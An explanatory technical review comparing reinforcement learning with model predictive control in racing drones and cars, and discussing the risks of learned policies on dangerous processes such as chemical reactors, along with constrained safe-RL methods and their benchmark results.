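*MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) made three changes to improve contouring control, which had lost in the drone-racing study a year earlier. The two papers share two authors.

The old controller kept the drone near the route by adding terms to the cost function at each gate, so it continually traded safety against speed. The new one surrounds the route with a tunnel that narrows at the gates. Inside the tunnel, the drone can take the fastest line.

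The second change added an aerodynamic correction, fitted to flight data from the same track, to the nominal model. The third was automatic tuning of the cost function's weights. With seven gates, the old cost function had 18 weights, and the new one has eight. A search algorithm tried 600 settings in simulation, flew three laps with each, and scored them by lap time plus a penalty for solver failures.

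| Controller on the real drone | Average lap time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old contouring control, automatically tuned | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| New version, nominal model | 5.41 s | 100% |
| New version, corrected model | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Learned policy | 5.35 s | 85% |

The planner was now about as fast as the learned policy and did not crash in ten flights of three laps each. Most of the gain in reliability seems to come from the tunnel, because automatic tuning did not make the old version reliable and the new one finished every lap without a corrected model. Krinner and colleagues proved that the controller always stays within rigid tunnel walls if its model is right, but that guarantee does not cover the flights, where they replaced the walls with steep penalties so that the solver could run fast enough.

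The rematch supports the original argument's claim that the choice of objective matters, but weakens its claim that planners are limited to a poor substitute for the real objective. The tuning step gave the planner a score based on lap time, which its own cost function could not express. The planner required what Krinner and colleagues call "considerable engineering effort" compared with RL. They had to fit the solver into the time available, handle steps at which it found no valid plan, compensate for delays, and translate its output into commands for the drone's low-level controller.

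### Cars at the limit of grip

Learned policies had beaten professional drivers in car racing simulators for several years, but planners still outperformed them on real cars. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, reversed that result with a one-eighth-scale car on a 17-metre indoor track. The policy's fastest lap was 0.078 seconds quicker than a leading MPC controller's and 0.286 seconds quicker than that of an expert driver who had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship.

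The policy depended heavily on a model. The team recorded 36 minutes of expert driving, fitted a physical model of the car and its tyres to the data, and included the lag of the steering and the motor. They then trained the policy entirely in simulation with this model, rewarding progress along the track. The policy's lead over MPC is small, and the team trained and tested it on a single track, so the result gives little evidence of how a policy would do on a new circuit.

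*Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) applied the same skills to safety. Standard stability systems try to prevent skids but are not designed to regain control once a car is sliding. Ilie and colleagues trained a policy to race, and it learned to drift in the process. They then trained it further to bring a sliding car back to straight driving. They compared it with MPC and with Stanley, a standard steering rule that held the car's speed constant. Out of 294 simulated skids, Stanley recovered from 38, MPC from 43 and the learned policy from 109. The skids were deliberately extreme, and no controller could recover from the worst ones.

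Tyre modelling explains much of the gap between MPC and the policy. In a skid, braking or accelerating reduces a tyre's sideways grip. The policy trained in a simulator that modelled this effect, but the full tyre model was too complex for MPC to solve in real time, so MPC used a simpler one that calculated only the sideways forces. Ilie and colleagues do not claim to have beaten the best MPC designed for drifting. On a real one-tenth-scale car, they compared the policy only with Stanley. The policy did better from all three starting skids, and from the hardest it recovered half the time, while Stanley never recovered.

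They describe RL as the strongest demonstrated approach to control at the limit of grip, citing the 2023 drone study and the 2025 car race. That is a fair reading of the car results, but it leaves out the drone rematch, in which planning and learning were about equally fast.

### How domain randomisation works

Ilie and colleagues give a typical recipe for varying the simulated plant. At the start of each training run, the program replaces each chosen parameter θ₀ with

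> θ = θ₀ (1 + ε)

where ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, cut off at ±0.15. If the nominal tyre friction is 1.0, one run might use 0.93 and the next 1.06. The value stays fixed during a run, and the policy does not observe it. Training therefore favours behaviour that works well on average across all these cars, and a cornering speed that only suits high friction leads to many penalties for leaving the track.

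This caution makes the car slower. A car's maximum cornering speed grows with the square root of friction, so a policy that must stay on the track with 15% less friction has to corner about 8% more slowly than the nominal friction would allow.

Czechmanowski and colleagues measured the trade-off with standard deviations of up to 0.1. As they varied friction more widely, lap times rose and the car strayed less from the track. When they also varied the mass, inertia and other parameters, the car was slower and strayed further than when they varied friction alone. They attributed this to the policy's lack of memory. It received only current readings and its last commands, so it could not infer which version of the car it was driving and had to use one compromise for all of them. A policy that receives a longer history can infer the plant's behaviour and adapt, which Reiter and colleagues describe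 as a form of meta-learning.

Choosing what to randomise also requires knowledge of the plant. Ilie and colleagues varied only the steering and motor limits, the steering lag, and the four most influential tyre parameters, because these were either uncertain or critical in a skid. Randomising a car's mass does not prepare a policy for a delay that the simulator omits. Czechmanowski and colleagues conclude that randomisation cannot make up for an inaccurate model.

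It can also be used outside RL. Krinner and colleagues tried it while tuning their planner, scoring each setting on ten variants of the drone. Lap times rose slightly, and they judged ten variants too few for real robustness.

### Moving the computation to the training phase

The racing controllers show how much computation a trained policy saves at run time. Krinner and colleagues' planner made a new plan 100 times a second, looking 0.8 seconds ahead in 20 steps. To keep up, it improved each plan only once, and it ran on a ground computer that sent commands to the drone by radio.

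Song and colleagues' policy is a neural network with 36 inputs, two layers of 256 units and four outputs. Computing one action takes about 76,000 multiplications, which a modern processor can do in well under a millisecond. The amount of computation is the same at every step, whereas a solver for a nonlinear problem may take longer than expected or fail to find a valid plan.

This speed requires long training. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained their car policy for 120 million steps of 0.05 seconds each, or about 69 days of driving, split across 400 simulated cars in parallel. A learned policy's horizon can also be much longer than a planner's. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward five seconds ahead still counts for about 37% of its value.

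A learned policy is harder to adapt than MPC when the system or task changes. MPC can use a new limit or target at its next step, and Krinner and colleagues could widen or narrow the tunnel between flights without retuning the controller. Reiter and colleagues note that an RL policy may need an entirely new set of training data after a change in the plant, the cost function or the operating range.

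### Letting RL tune the planner

Planning and learning can also be combined. Reiter and colleagues classify the combinations by how they use MPC. It can supply actions for the policy to imitate, form part of the controller that runs the plant, or provide value estimates during training. The closest thing to a middle position is to let MPC control the plant and use RL to adjust MPC's settings.

*Reinforcement Learning over Model Predictive Control* (Reinhardt, 2026) describes a controller that solves the usual MPC problem, except that the model, the step costs, the limits and the estimate of costs beyond the horizon all contain adjustable numbers, collectively called φ.

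RL then uses this whole controller as the policy instead of a neural network. One round of learning typically works as follows.

1. MPC runs the plant with the present φ, and the program records the states, actions and real costs.
2. From these records, the RL algorithm estimates how the total cost would change if the action in each state were slightly different.
3. The program differentiates the MPC solution to find how each action would change if φ were slightly different.
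4. It combines the two results and moves φ in the direction that lowers the real cost.

Step 3 is harder than with a neural network because the action is the solution of an optimisation problem rather than the output of an explicit formula. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Model-based Control* describes how to compute the derivative using the implicit function theorem. It also covers Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by trial, without the derivative. Krinner and colleagues tuned their racing planner this way, so the planner that caught up with RL was partly learned.

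The tuning aims for good performance on the real plant rather than accurate predictions, and those aims can conflict. Suppose a tank earns more the fuller it is, but overflows above 2.4 m, and random surges add or remove up to 0.1 m. A model that predicts the average level correctly leads MPC to aim for exactly 2.4 m, so the tank overflows about half the time. A less accurate model that predicts levels 0.1 m too high controls the tank better, because it leads MPC to fill the tank only to 2.3 m, where surges can't make it overflow.

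Reinhardt cites a 2026 theorem by Anand and colleagues showing that the model giving the best control is not in general the one that best fits the data. In the tank example, lowering the limit to 2.3 m in MPC's constraints has the same effect as distorting the model. More generally, a 2019 theorem shows that, under mild technical conditions, some φ makes MPC optimal even when its model cannot describe the plant accurately, provided the cost, the constraints and the value at the horizon are all flexible enough. The theorem shows only that such a φ exists, and RL may not find it.

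In practice, the benefit of tuning MPC with RL varies widely. Reinhardt recommends fitting the model to data first and then tuning with RL. For linear plants with quadratic costs, the two steps lead to the same answer, so the second adds nothing. The gains are disappointing when MPC holds a plant at a fixed target, a common industrial task, but are often good otherwise. The tuned controller still needs a solver at run time, and most RL algorithms were designed for neural networks. But learning starts from a controller that already works, and engineers can inspect the controller's plans.

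An engineer who uses this method on a dangerous plant also has to decide which parts of φ to let RL change. If those parts include the safety limits, tuning can loosen the limits as well as tighten them.

### When learning has the advantage

Engineers on both sides largely agree on the conditions that favour learning. Most of them appear in Reiter and colleagues' comparison of the two methods or in the racing studies:

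- The real objective is hard to plan for, because its rewards are delayed, change abruptly or depend on events far beyond a practical horizon.
- A simulator can supply millions of trials cheaply, so that crashes during training do no harm.
- The best available model is too slow or complex for a solver to use in real time, or the controller has little computing power.
- The controller must work from raw inputs such as camera images, which are hard to turn into the state of a physical model.
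- The model's errors affect performance and follow a pattern that a policy can learn, as the screening test described earlier tries to establish.
- The plant and the task will change little after training.

Researchers still disagree about whether learning performs better when the planner or classical controller is developed with equal care. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examined this for quadrotors that follow a moving target, comparing RL with geometric control, a classical feedback law that does not plan ahead. Its survey of earlier work includes four studies that compared a learned policy with a classical controller. None of the four had tuned the classical controller for the objective being measured, and some had also withheld information from it about where the target was going next.

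Kunapuli and colleagues gave the RL policy and the geometric controller the same objective, practice trajectories and advance information. They tuned the geometric controller's eight settings automatically, using the reward that trained the policy. Most of RL's reported lead then disappeared. The policy recovered faster from a disturbance, but the geometric controller was more accurate once it had settled. This agrees with the finding that RL did no better than MPC when both followed the same timetable.

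Song and colleagues argue that splitting a task into a planned path and a controller that follows it limits performance, however well engineers tune the parts. The rematch suggests that the split limits performance less than it seemed to in 2023, at least on one track. But matching the policy with MPC took specialist work on the solver, the constraints and the delays. A team with a good simulator and little experience of MPC might reasonably choose RL even if the two methods would end up equally fast.

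## What can go wrong when a learned policy runs a dangerous process

A chemical company cannot risk accidents while it develops a policy the way a drone racing team can. In a stirred reactor whose reaction releases heat, the controller sets the feed of reactant and the flow of cooling water. If the reactor gets too hot, the reaction speeds up and can release heat faster than the cooling removes it, a condition called thermal runaway. A policy can cause this during training or long after training has ended.

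### Exploration on a live plant

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary learner explores at random and repeats undesirable actions many times before it learns to avoid them.

Suppose the reactor's controller acts once a minute and chooses at random 5% of the time. That makes 72 random actions a day. If one random action in 1,000 is dangerous, such as full feed with the cooling shut, a dangerous action will occur about once every two weeks on average. Cutting the random share to 0.5% lengthens the interval to about 20 weeks, but it also gives the learner only a tenth as much data on the effects of unusual actions.

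This estimate leaves out the learner's non-random choices, which can be worse early on. Model-free algorithms typically start with every action's value at zero, according to Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*. If the reward is the negative of a cost, the actions already tried have negative values while the untried ones stay at zero. A learner that always picks the highest-valued action will then try the untried ones one after another, including full feed into a hot reactor, even without any random exploration.

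A large reactor heats up slowly, so a single minute of wrong cooling may do no harm, but the learner also gets very little information from it. Some algorithms therefore add gradually drifting noise to their actions, as DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions, traditionally does. This noise can keep a valve away from its usual setting for many minutes at a time, which gives the learner more information but also allows more time for the temperature to climb.

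### Rewards that omit a hazard

Suppose a reactor's reward rises with the amount of product and falls with the use of cooling water, but its designers forgot to include pressure. Running hotter makes more product and uses less water, so the policy learns to keep the pressure just below the point where the relief valve opens. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, and the danger does not show up in the reward.

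*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes milder cases from a system that learns to set the chilled-water valves in a hotel. The reward balanced comfort against energy use. It included a bonus for using less energy than a unit's target, but the team set this to zero because the system could earn it by closing the valve and letting comfort collapse. The comfort penalty was also flawed because it stopped growing once the temperature was 2 °C from its target. In one simulated training run, the temperature was more than 2 °C off target for 11 to 51% of the time.

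Designers can add a penalty or a cost budget for a hazard, but only for one they have thought of.

### States absent from training

A neural network outputs an action for any reading, including readings unlike anything in its training data. If the reactor policy was trained on feed between 15 and 25 °C, nothing in training determined what it does when the feed arrives at 2 °C. It might sensibly cut the cooling, or it might open the feed valve fully.

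Ali and colleagues found gaps in their policy's training data as soon as it received live data. The fans in the hotel's fan-coil units were always on in the training records, but they were off in 23% of the live readings. The policy also recommended swinging the valve between its extremes on a type of unit it had never trained on. Nobody was affected, because the system has run only in "shadow mode", in which it logs its advice while the old controller runs the units.

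Dangerous states are especially likely to be missing from the training data. As a policy gets better at keeping the reactor cool, it gets less practice at bringing an overheated one under control. Engineers can start training runs from an emergency state in a simulator, but they would not do that on the real plant.

### Errors in the simulator

If the real cooling valve takes 30 seconds to open but the simulated one opens instantly, a policy trained in the simulator may learn to run the process hot and cool it at the last moment. This works in the simulator, but in the plant the valve would open too late.

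*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a similar omission in a robot boat that collects floating waste. One policy was trained without the limits on how fast the actuators can change. In field tests, its excess rotation was about 2.15 radians, compared with about 0.2 for the policy trained with the limits, and it used roughly twice as much energy. Simulated tests gave nearly the same figure as the field tests, so better simulation can expose such a problem before launch if the engineers know about the missing effect.

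A simulator built from plant records can reproduce the old controller's behavior instead of the process's response to it. In Ali and colleagues' hotel, the old controller opened the valve when a room was hot, so open valves and hot rooms appear together in the logs. Their first simulator predicted what would happen next by looking up the most similar recorded moments, and for some units it reproduced this pattern instead of the valve's effect on the room. A reactor simulator with the same flaw could teach a policy to shut off the cooling to lower the temperature, because heavy cooling and high temperatures appear together in the records.

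Ali and colleagues caught the error by checking the simulator against the raw data. On 26 of 45 units, energy use in the simulator fell when the valve opened or rose when it closed. They added physical corrections and later abandoned the simulator.

Even a simulator that passes such checks may be wrong about extremes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a simulator can be accurate on average but not in the tail, and advises anyone who claims safety to validate it there. For the reactor, this means comparing simulated and measured temperatures in the hottest minutes of the year, as well as the mean temperature. However, a plant that has never had a runaway has no runaway data to compare with the simulation.

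### Faulty sensors and hidden state

The policy acts on sensor readings, which can be wrong. If a thermometer sticks at 80 °C while the reactor climbs to 95 °C, the policy keeps the cooling at the low level that would be right for 80 °C.

Readings can also be correct but incomplete. When a reaction starts slowly, unreacted material builds up in the tank while the temperature looks normal, and later it may react all at once. A policy that receives only the current temperature cannot distinguish this tank from a safe one. It also needs the feed history or an estimate of the amount of unreacted material. Devarakonda and colleagues note that most RL algorithms assume a fully observed state, and that learning can require exponentially more samples when the state is only partly observed.

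Experiments with bad readings have given mixed results. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that random noise on the observations caused consistently high losses for a policy trained with PPO on the simulated Half-Cheetah robot. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* found that controllers using RL had the lowest average error on a simple simulated plant with drifting, noisy and frozen readings. But RL there only adjusted the settings of a conventional controller within fixed bounds, which is much easier to do safely than setting the valve directly.

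Faults can also corrupt the learning itself. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a field trial in home heating and cooling, describes what happens when the network drops a command but the log records it as executed. Model predictive control with a fixed model loses only that action, but a policy that learns as it runs also attributes the next temperature to an action that never happened, and may adjust accordingly. Reading the setting back from the thermostat before the policy learns from the logged action prevents this error.

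### Wear and other changes in the plant

A policy that matches the plant on the first day can become dangerous later. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) explains how this happens in a reactor like the one above. Deposits slowly build up on the surfaces that carry heat away (fouling), so the cooling valve has to open further to hold the same temperature. Once the valve is fully open, the only way left to hold the temperature is to reduce the feed. A policy trained only on a clean reactor may never have needed to do that.

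Conventional controllers have this problem too. The most common type, PID, responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* notes that PID often performs poorly on plants that change over time unless engineers retune it. A fair comparison therefore exposes learned and conventional controllers to the same faults.

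*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark based on a chemical plant. It tested the controllers under sensor noise, delays, drift, process disturbances and sticking valves. A run counted as a failure if its score for limit violations, worst-case behaviour and recovery time fell below a threshold. A controller was classed as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of scenarios.

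| Controller | Unsafe deployments |
|---|---|
| Learned policy (PPO) | 29.4% |
| PID | 22.3% |
| MPC | 18.7% |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% |

The plain learned policy, PPO, did worst, although it recovered from disturbances faster than the others. Four learning methods with built-in safety had rates between 10.6% and 14.2%, lower than ordinary MPC's. The results are therefore evidence against plain PPO more than against learning in general. The limits on the paper machine concerned the paper's weight and moisture, so an "unsafe" controller may only have produced bad paper.

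Tests on other systems suggest that how well a learned policy copes depends largely on which part of the plant changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026), a learned policy handled actuator failures better than the baseline controller, but it was less stable when the craft's inertia changed and much less stable from unfamiliar starting attitudes. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) simulated a partial loss of thrust that the policy had never trained on. The policy still recovered from sizeable pushes, while MPC failed in almost every test. However, MPC had no information about the fault, and estimating it during flight would probably have helped a lot.

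Some learned controllers degrade only slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tests a policy on simulated houses with worse insulation and windows than the one it trained on. Average departures from the comfort range stayed near 0.1 °C in most cases and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst, but energy use rose in every case. In simulated manufacturing, *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports that performance fell by less than 7.5% on average under noise and machine failures.

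Averages like these are reassuring for a house or an assembly line, but not for a reactor, because a reactor's average temperature over a year can stay close to its target even if the year includes a runaway.

### Operators who cannot tell why the policy acts

If the policy halves the reactor's feed, it may be responding to the first signs of a runaway or to a drifting sensor. With a PID controller, the operator can see which error caused the change, and MPC can display the temperatures it predicted. A neural network outputs only the new valve position. An operator who overrides it may undo a correct response, but one who always accepts its decisions no longer provides a check.

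One response is to approximate the policy with a simpler model that people can read. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* does this, and also plots the policy's actions, for a submarine reactor that has lost a coolant pump. Coolant can still circulate by natural convection, but the usual models no longer hold, so the policy learns from a simulator. These methods can reveal an obviously wrong rule, but they help less with a rare mistake, because the approximation may differ from the policy in exactly the state where the mistake occurs.

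### Why testing cannot show that rare failures are rare

If engineers cannot verify a policy by reading it, they can run it and count failures. Suppose it runs for n hours without one. If the chance of failure in any hour is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. With 95% confidence, then,

> p is at most about 3/n

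A year (8,760 hours) without failure puts the upper bound on the failure rate at one every four months. To show that failures occur less than once per 100,000 hours, the policy must run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without one. Even a policy that meets this target could fail about every 11 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required running time rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

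The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that failures in different hours are independent, that the test conditions match later operation and that someone notices every failure. Fouling breaks the first assumption. If the policy keeps learning, each update also produces a different policy, and the earlier hours are only indirect evidence about it. Thirty-four plants could collect the required hours in one year, but only if they were alike in every respect that affects safety.

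The same arithmetic applies to PID and MPC, but engineers can often analyze those controllers as well, for example by calculating how far the plant can depart from its model before the loop becomes unstable. Such analysis is much harder for a large neural network.

Fusion research illustrates the shortage of hours. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a policy that was trained in a simulator and then controlled the height of the plasma in a real device. The policy was about as accurate as PID and used less actuator effort. The comparison covered seven shots, and each controller ran for a tenth of a second in each shot. This is good evidence that the policy works, but it gives almost no information about rare failures.

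A thousand simulated reactors running at 100 times real speed would complete 300,000 hours of simulated operation in three hours, but the resulting bound would apply only to failures in the simulator.

Jang and colleagues reduce the number of simulated tests needed by concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. Their method needed about 152 runs per policy, compared with 280 and 320 for two alternatives. Of the policies it approved, 4.4% were unsafe. That figure rose to 7.2% when operating conditions differed from the assumed ones by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Updating the test with recent data lowered the 19.4% to 9.2%.

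Their standard also allowed a policy to fail in up to 5% of scenarios. By the 3/n rule, 60 runs without a failure, drawn at random from those scenarios, would be enough to show that a policy met this standard. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 runs would take 300,000 runs without a failure.

### Keeping the learner off the plant

Sceptics conclude that nobody should let a policy learn on a dangerous process, because exploration will eventually cause an accident and no practical test can show that the finished policy is safe. Devarakonda and colleagues cite a similar suggestion by Swan and colleagues that relying on sampled rewards may be intrinsically unsafe for real processes. Krasowski and colleagues, by contrast, consider methods that learn about safety from experience promising where unsafe actions do no major damage, but hold that hard guarantees require a model that covers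 the plant's safety-relevant behaviour.

The usual reply is that engineers can train a policy away from the plant, either in a simulator, as the racing teams did, or on past records. They then install it only when it is finished, perhaps in stages, with the policy first advising the operators.

Buildings and data centres provide some evidence that a policy can learn from a model or from records and then run the real system. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a policy that trained on a simplified model of a building and then ran in that building for a two-month cooling season. It controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller, without using more energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14 to 21% from a policy that learned from records and then ran in a production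 data centre. In an earlier review, only 11% of the studies of RL in buildings had run a policy in a real building.

Training a policy in a simulator or on past records, instead of on the plant, removes the danger from exploration. It doesn't protect against an omitted hazard, a failed sensor or a fouled heat exchanger, and it makes the policy more dependent on the simulator or the records. If a process has no usable model, it may not have a trustworthy simulator either.

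An algorithm that learns only from records can overestimate the value of an action that operators never took, and no trial corrects the mistake. When Ali and colleagues trained a policy on the hotel's records without extra safeguards, its valve settings drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller's. They now add a term that keeps each new version close to the policy already in service, which limits both the damage from a wrong estimate and how much the policy can improve in one update.

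Engineers may also want to resume training a policy after installing it. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reactor policy on a physical model, then fine-tunes it with data from the running process because the model may not match the plant. These adjustments can be much smaller than those made when learning from scratch. But the policy is still learning on the plant, and each adjustment makes its earlier failure-free hours weaker evidence of safety.

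## The case for building safety into the training objective

Many RL researchers add the hazard to the training objective, so that the policy learns to avoid accidents the same way it learns the task. According to Krasowski and colleagues, most research on safe RL takes this approach, and its main advantage is that it doesn't require a model of the plant. The algorithm needs only a signal that something has gone wrong, such as a high-temperature alarm or a switch on the relief valve, and it learns from experience which actions tend to trigger that signal.

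This suits the cases where engineers fall back on RL, because they can usually provide an alarm even when they can't provide the predictions a supervisor needs.

### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward after every accident. Suppose a batch reactor can run at two temperatures. The cooler setting earns 100 per batch and never causes a runaway. The hotter one earns 110, but one batch in 100 runs away. With a penalty of P per runaway, the hotter setting earns on average

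> 110 − 0.01 × P

per batch. If the engineers set P to 500, that comes to 105, and a learner that works perfectly will choose the hotter setting. Over 1,000 batches it earns 5,000 more than the cooler setting would, even after paying for ten runaways. The cooler setting wins only if P is above 1,000.

That threshold depends on the accident rate and on the extra reward from taking the risk, and engineers without a model don't know either in advance. Setting a huge penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the reactor ran away once in 100,000 batches even at the cooler setting, any penalty above 10 million would teach the policy to leave the reactor off.

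The right penalty weight also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The highest weight that preserved at least 75% of the unpenalised reward was 1 on one task, 10 on two and 30 on the other two.

### From a penalty to a budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) replaces the penalty with a budget. It keeps the reward r and adds a separate cost c, for example 1 for each runaway and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

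> maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]
>
> subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs and d is the budget. Engineers can choose a budget such as one runaway in 1,000 batches without deciding how much product a runaway is worth.

Most algorithms solve this with the Lagrangian method, which brings back the penalty but adjusts its size automatically. Let R be the policy's average reward and C its average cost. The policy maximises R − λ(C − d), and after each round of training the algorithm updates the multiplier λ:

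> λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

The penalty λ therefore rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it. The step size α sets how fast λ changes.

For the reactor, take a budget of 0.001 runaways per batch and α = 11,000, and ignore discounting.

1. At λ = 0 the policy chooses the hotter setting. C is 0.01, so λ rises by 11,000 × 0.009 = 99.
2. The same thing happens in the next ten rounds, which takes λ to 1,089.
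3. With λ above 1,000, the policy switches to the cooler setting. C drops to 0, and λ falls by 11 per round.
4. After nine cool rounds λ is at 990. The policy returns to the hotter setting for one round, λ jumps back to 1,089, and the cycle repeats.

One round in ten is now hot, so the runaway rate averages 0.001, which is exactly the budget. But if engineers stop training at a hot round, they will install a policy with ten times the permitted rate. Training also causes runaways before reaching this point, about 110 in the first eleven rounds if measuring C takes 1,000 batches per round.

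Real policies change more gradually, but they oscillate too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier λ is a running total of past violations, like the accumulated-error term of a PID controller, so it both rises and falls late. A popular remedy adds PID's other two terms. Zhang and colleagues go further by using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to estimate disturbances from noise and the changing policy. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the multiplier's update with one that avoids jumps between extremes, and they met the average-cost budget in all six test settings.

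An older alternative, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), enforces the budget within each update. Achiam and colleagues published it in 2017 as an extension of trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that lets the policy change only slightly at a time. CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within the budget. In theory, this limits how far any single update can take the policy over the budget. A later variant improves the reward first and then moves the policy back towards the safe set. Recent papers mostly use CPO as a baseline.

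### Benchmark results after training

Researchers usually compare these methods on *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated robot tasks that succeeded OpenAI's Safety Gym. Some tasks impose a speed limit on a running robot, and others place hazards around goals or buttons the robot must reach. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) tested several methods on eight of the tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per run of up to 1,000 steps. They trained five policies per method and tested each on 100 runs. The table gives average reward and average cost for half of the tasks.

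| Task | Lagrangian (SAC) | CPO | SGPC (SAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, speed limit | 3,322; cost 195.3 | 1,802; cost 30.4 | 2,658; cost 0.0 |
| Walker, speed limit | 921; cost 27.1 | 1,520; cost 44.9 | 2,831; cost 1.5 |
| Point robot, goals | 20.6; cost 21.3 | 7.1; cost 19.4 | 25.6; cost 12.6 |
| Point robot, buttons | 32.6; cost 26.9 | 12.0; cost 31.1 | 29.4; cost 14.4 |

SGPC is Liu and colleagues' addition to the Lagrangian method. When a learned estimate of future cost rates an action as unsafe, the algorithm tries small random changes to the action and pulls the policy towards one with a lower predicted cost. The multiplier on this pull never decreases, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy drifts back towards unsafe actions. SGPC changes only the training updates, not the executed actions.

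Across all eight tasks, the plain Lagrangian method exceeded the budget on four, CPO on six and SGPC on none. CPO was still improving on several tasks when training ended, so more steps might have helped. On Half-Cheetah, the Lagrangian method's cost averaged 195, with a standard deviation of 389, which is what one would expect if four of the five policies obeyed the speed limit and the fifth broke it at nearly every step.

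Tightening the budget did not reliably help either. With TD3, another standard algorithm, the plain Lagrangian method had an average cost on a hopping robot of 73 with a budget of 25, 7 with a budget of 15, and 390 with a budget of 5. SGPC stayed within the tighter budgets on all four tasks that Liu and colleagues tried, so the failure is not inherent in training with a budget.

### Violations during training

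The figures above describe finished policies. Zhang and colleagues also measured violations during training, on one task where a car pushes a box and another where a racing car drives to goals. PPO with the plain Lagrangian method violated constraints for 68% of training on the first task and 81% on the second. ADRC reduced this to 42% and 47%. The best combination they tried, ADRC with TRPO, still had rates of 29% and 34%.

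ADRC's improvement depends partly on allowing violations at the start. An untrained policy is usually far over the budget, and forcing it to comply at once makes λ overshoot. The method therefore starts with a budget equal to the current cost and tightens it gradually. That is sensible in a simulator, but on a live reactor it would mean allowing real safety violations while the budget is being tightened.

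Violations became rarer after training but did not stop. On a swimming robot, the trained ADRC policies had violation rates of 12% and 14%, depending on the underlying algorithm, compared with 38% and 28% for the PID versions.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, counted training violations for CPO and for plain SAC with a simple implicit penalty, in which the run ended at the first violation and the robot lost all later reward. CPO had the most violations on one task and SAC on the other. SAC's violation count levelled off as the policy improved, which shows that it learned to avoid the hazards, but only after hitting them repeatedly.

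### What an average permits

Oh and colleagues prove that learning behind an ideal supervisor does not reduce long-run performance. They also object to the CMDP itself, because a budget on expected cost still permits rare catastrophes. If the budget is 0.01 explosions per run, a policy that causes an explosion once in 100 runs satisfies it. Under that policy, a reactor that makes three batches a day would explode about once a month.

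The budget could be much smaller, say one explosion in a million runs, but the algorithm would then have to measure the rate of an event it almost never observes. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, confirming that a single policy meets this budget takes about three million runs without an explosion.

An average can also hide dangerous runs. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a simulated double pendulum on which safety and performance conflict. CPO and the Lagrangian method both learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the safety budget on average, but some individual runs were about as unsafe as those of a policy trained with no constraint. The pendulum's motion was deterministic, so random disturbances don't explain the unsafe runs.

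Defenders of constrained training can answer that these are objections to averages, and that the objective can include stricter constraints.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the predicted future cost to be zero from every state. A single penalty weight λ would make the policy too cautious when the system is safe and not cautious enough near hazards, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues train a neural network that outputs a separate λ for each state. In a navigation task, the network learned to raise the penalty around obstacles as the robot's speed, and so its braking distance, increased.

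Such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single λ does, because a correction in one state also affects similar states. The new method reduced this problem and beat earlier methods on both reward and cost. In the experiments, though, Zhang, Yang and colleagues relaxed the limit from 0 to 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too cautious. If each violation has a cost of 1, the relaxed limit would allow an action with a 10% chance of causing an immediate violation.

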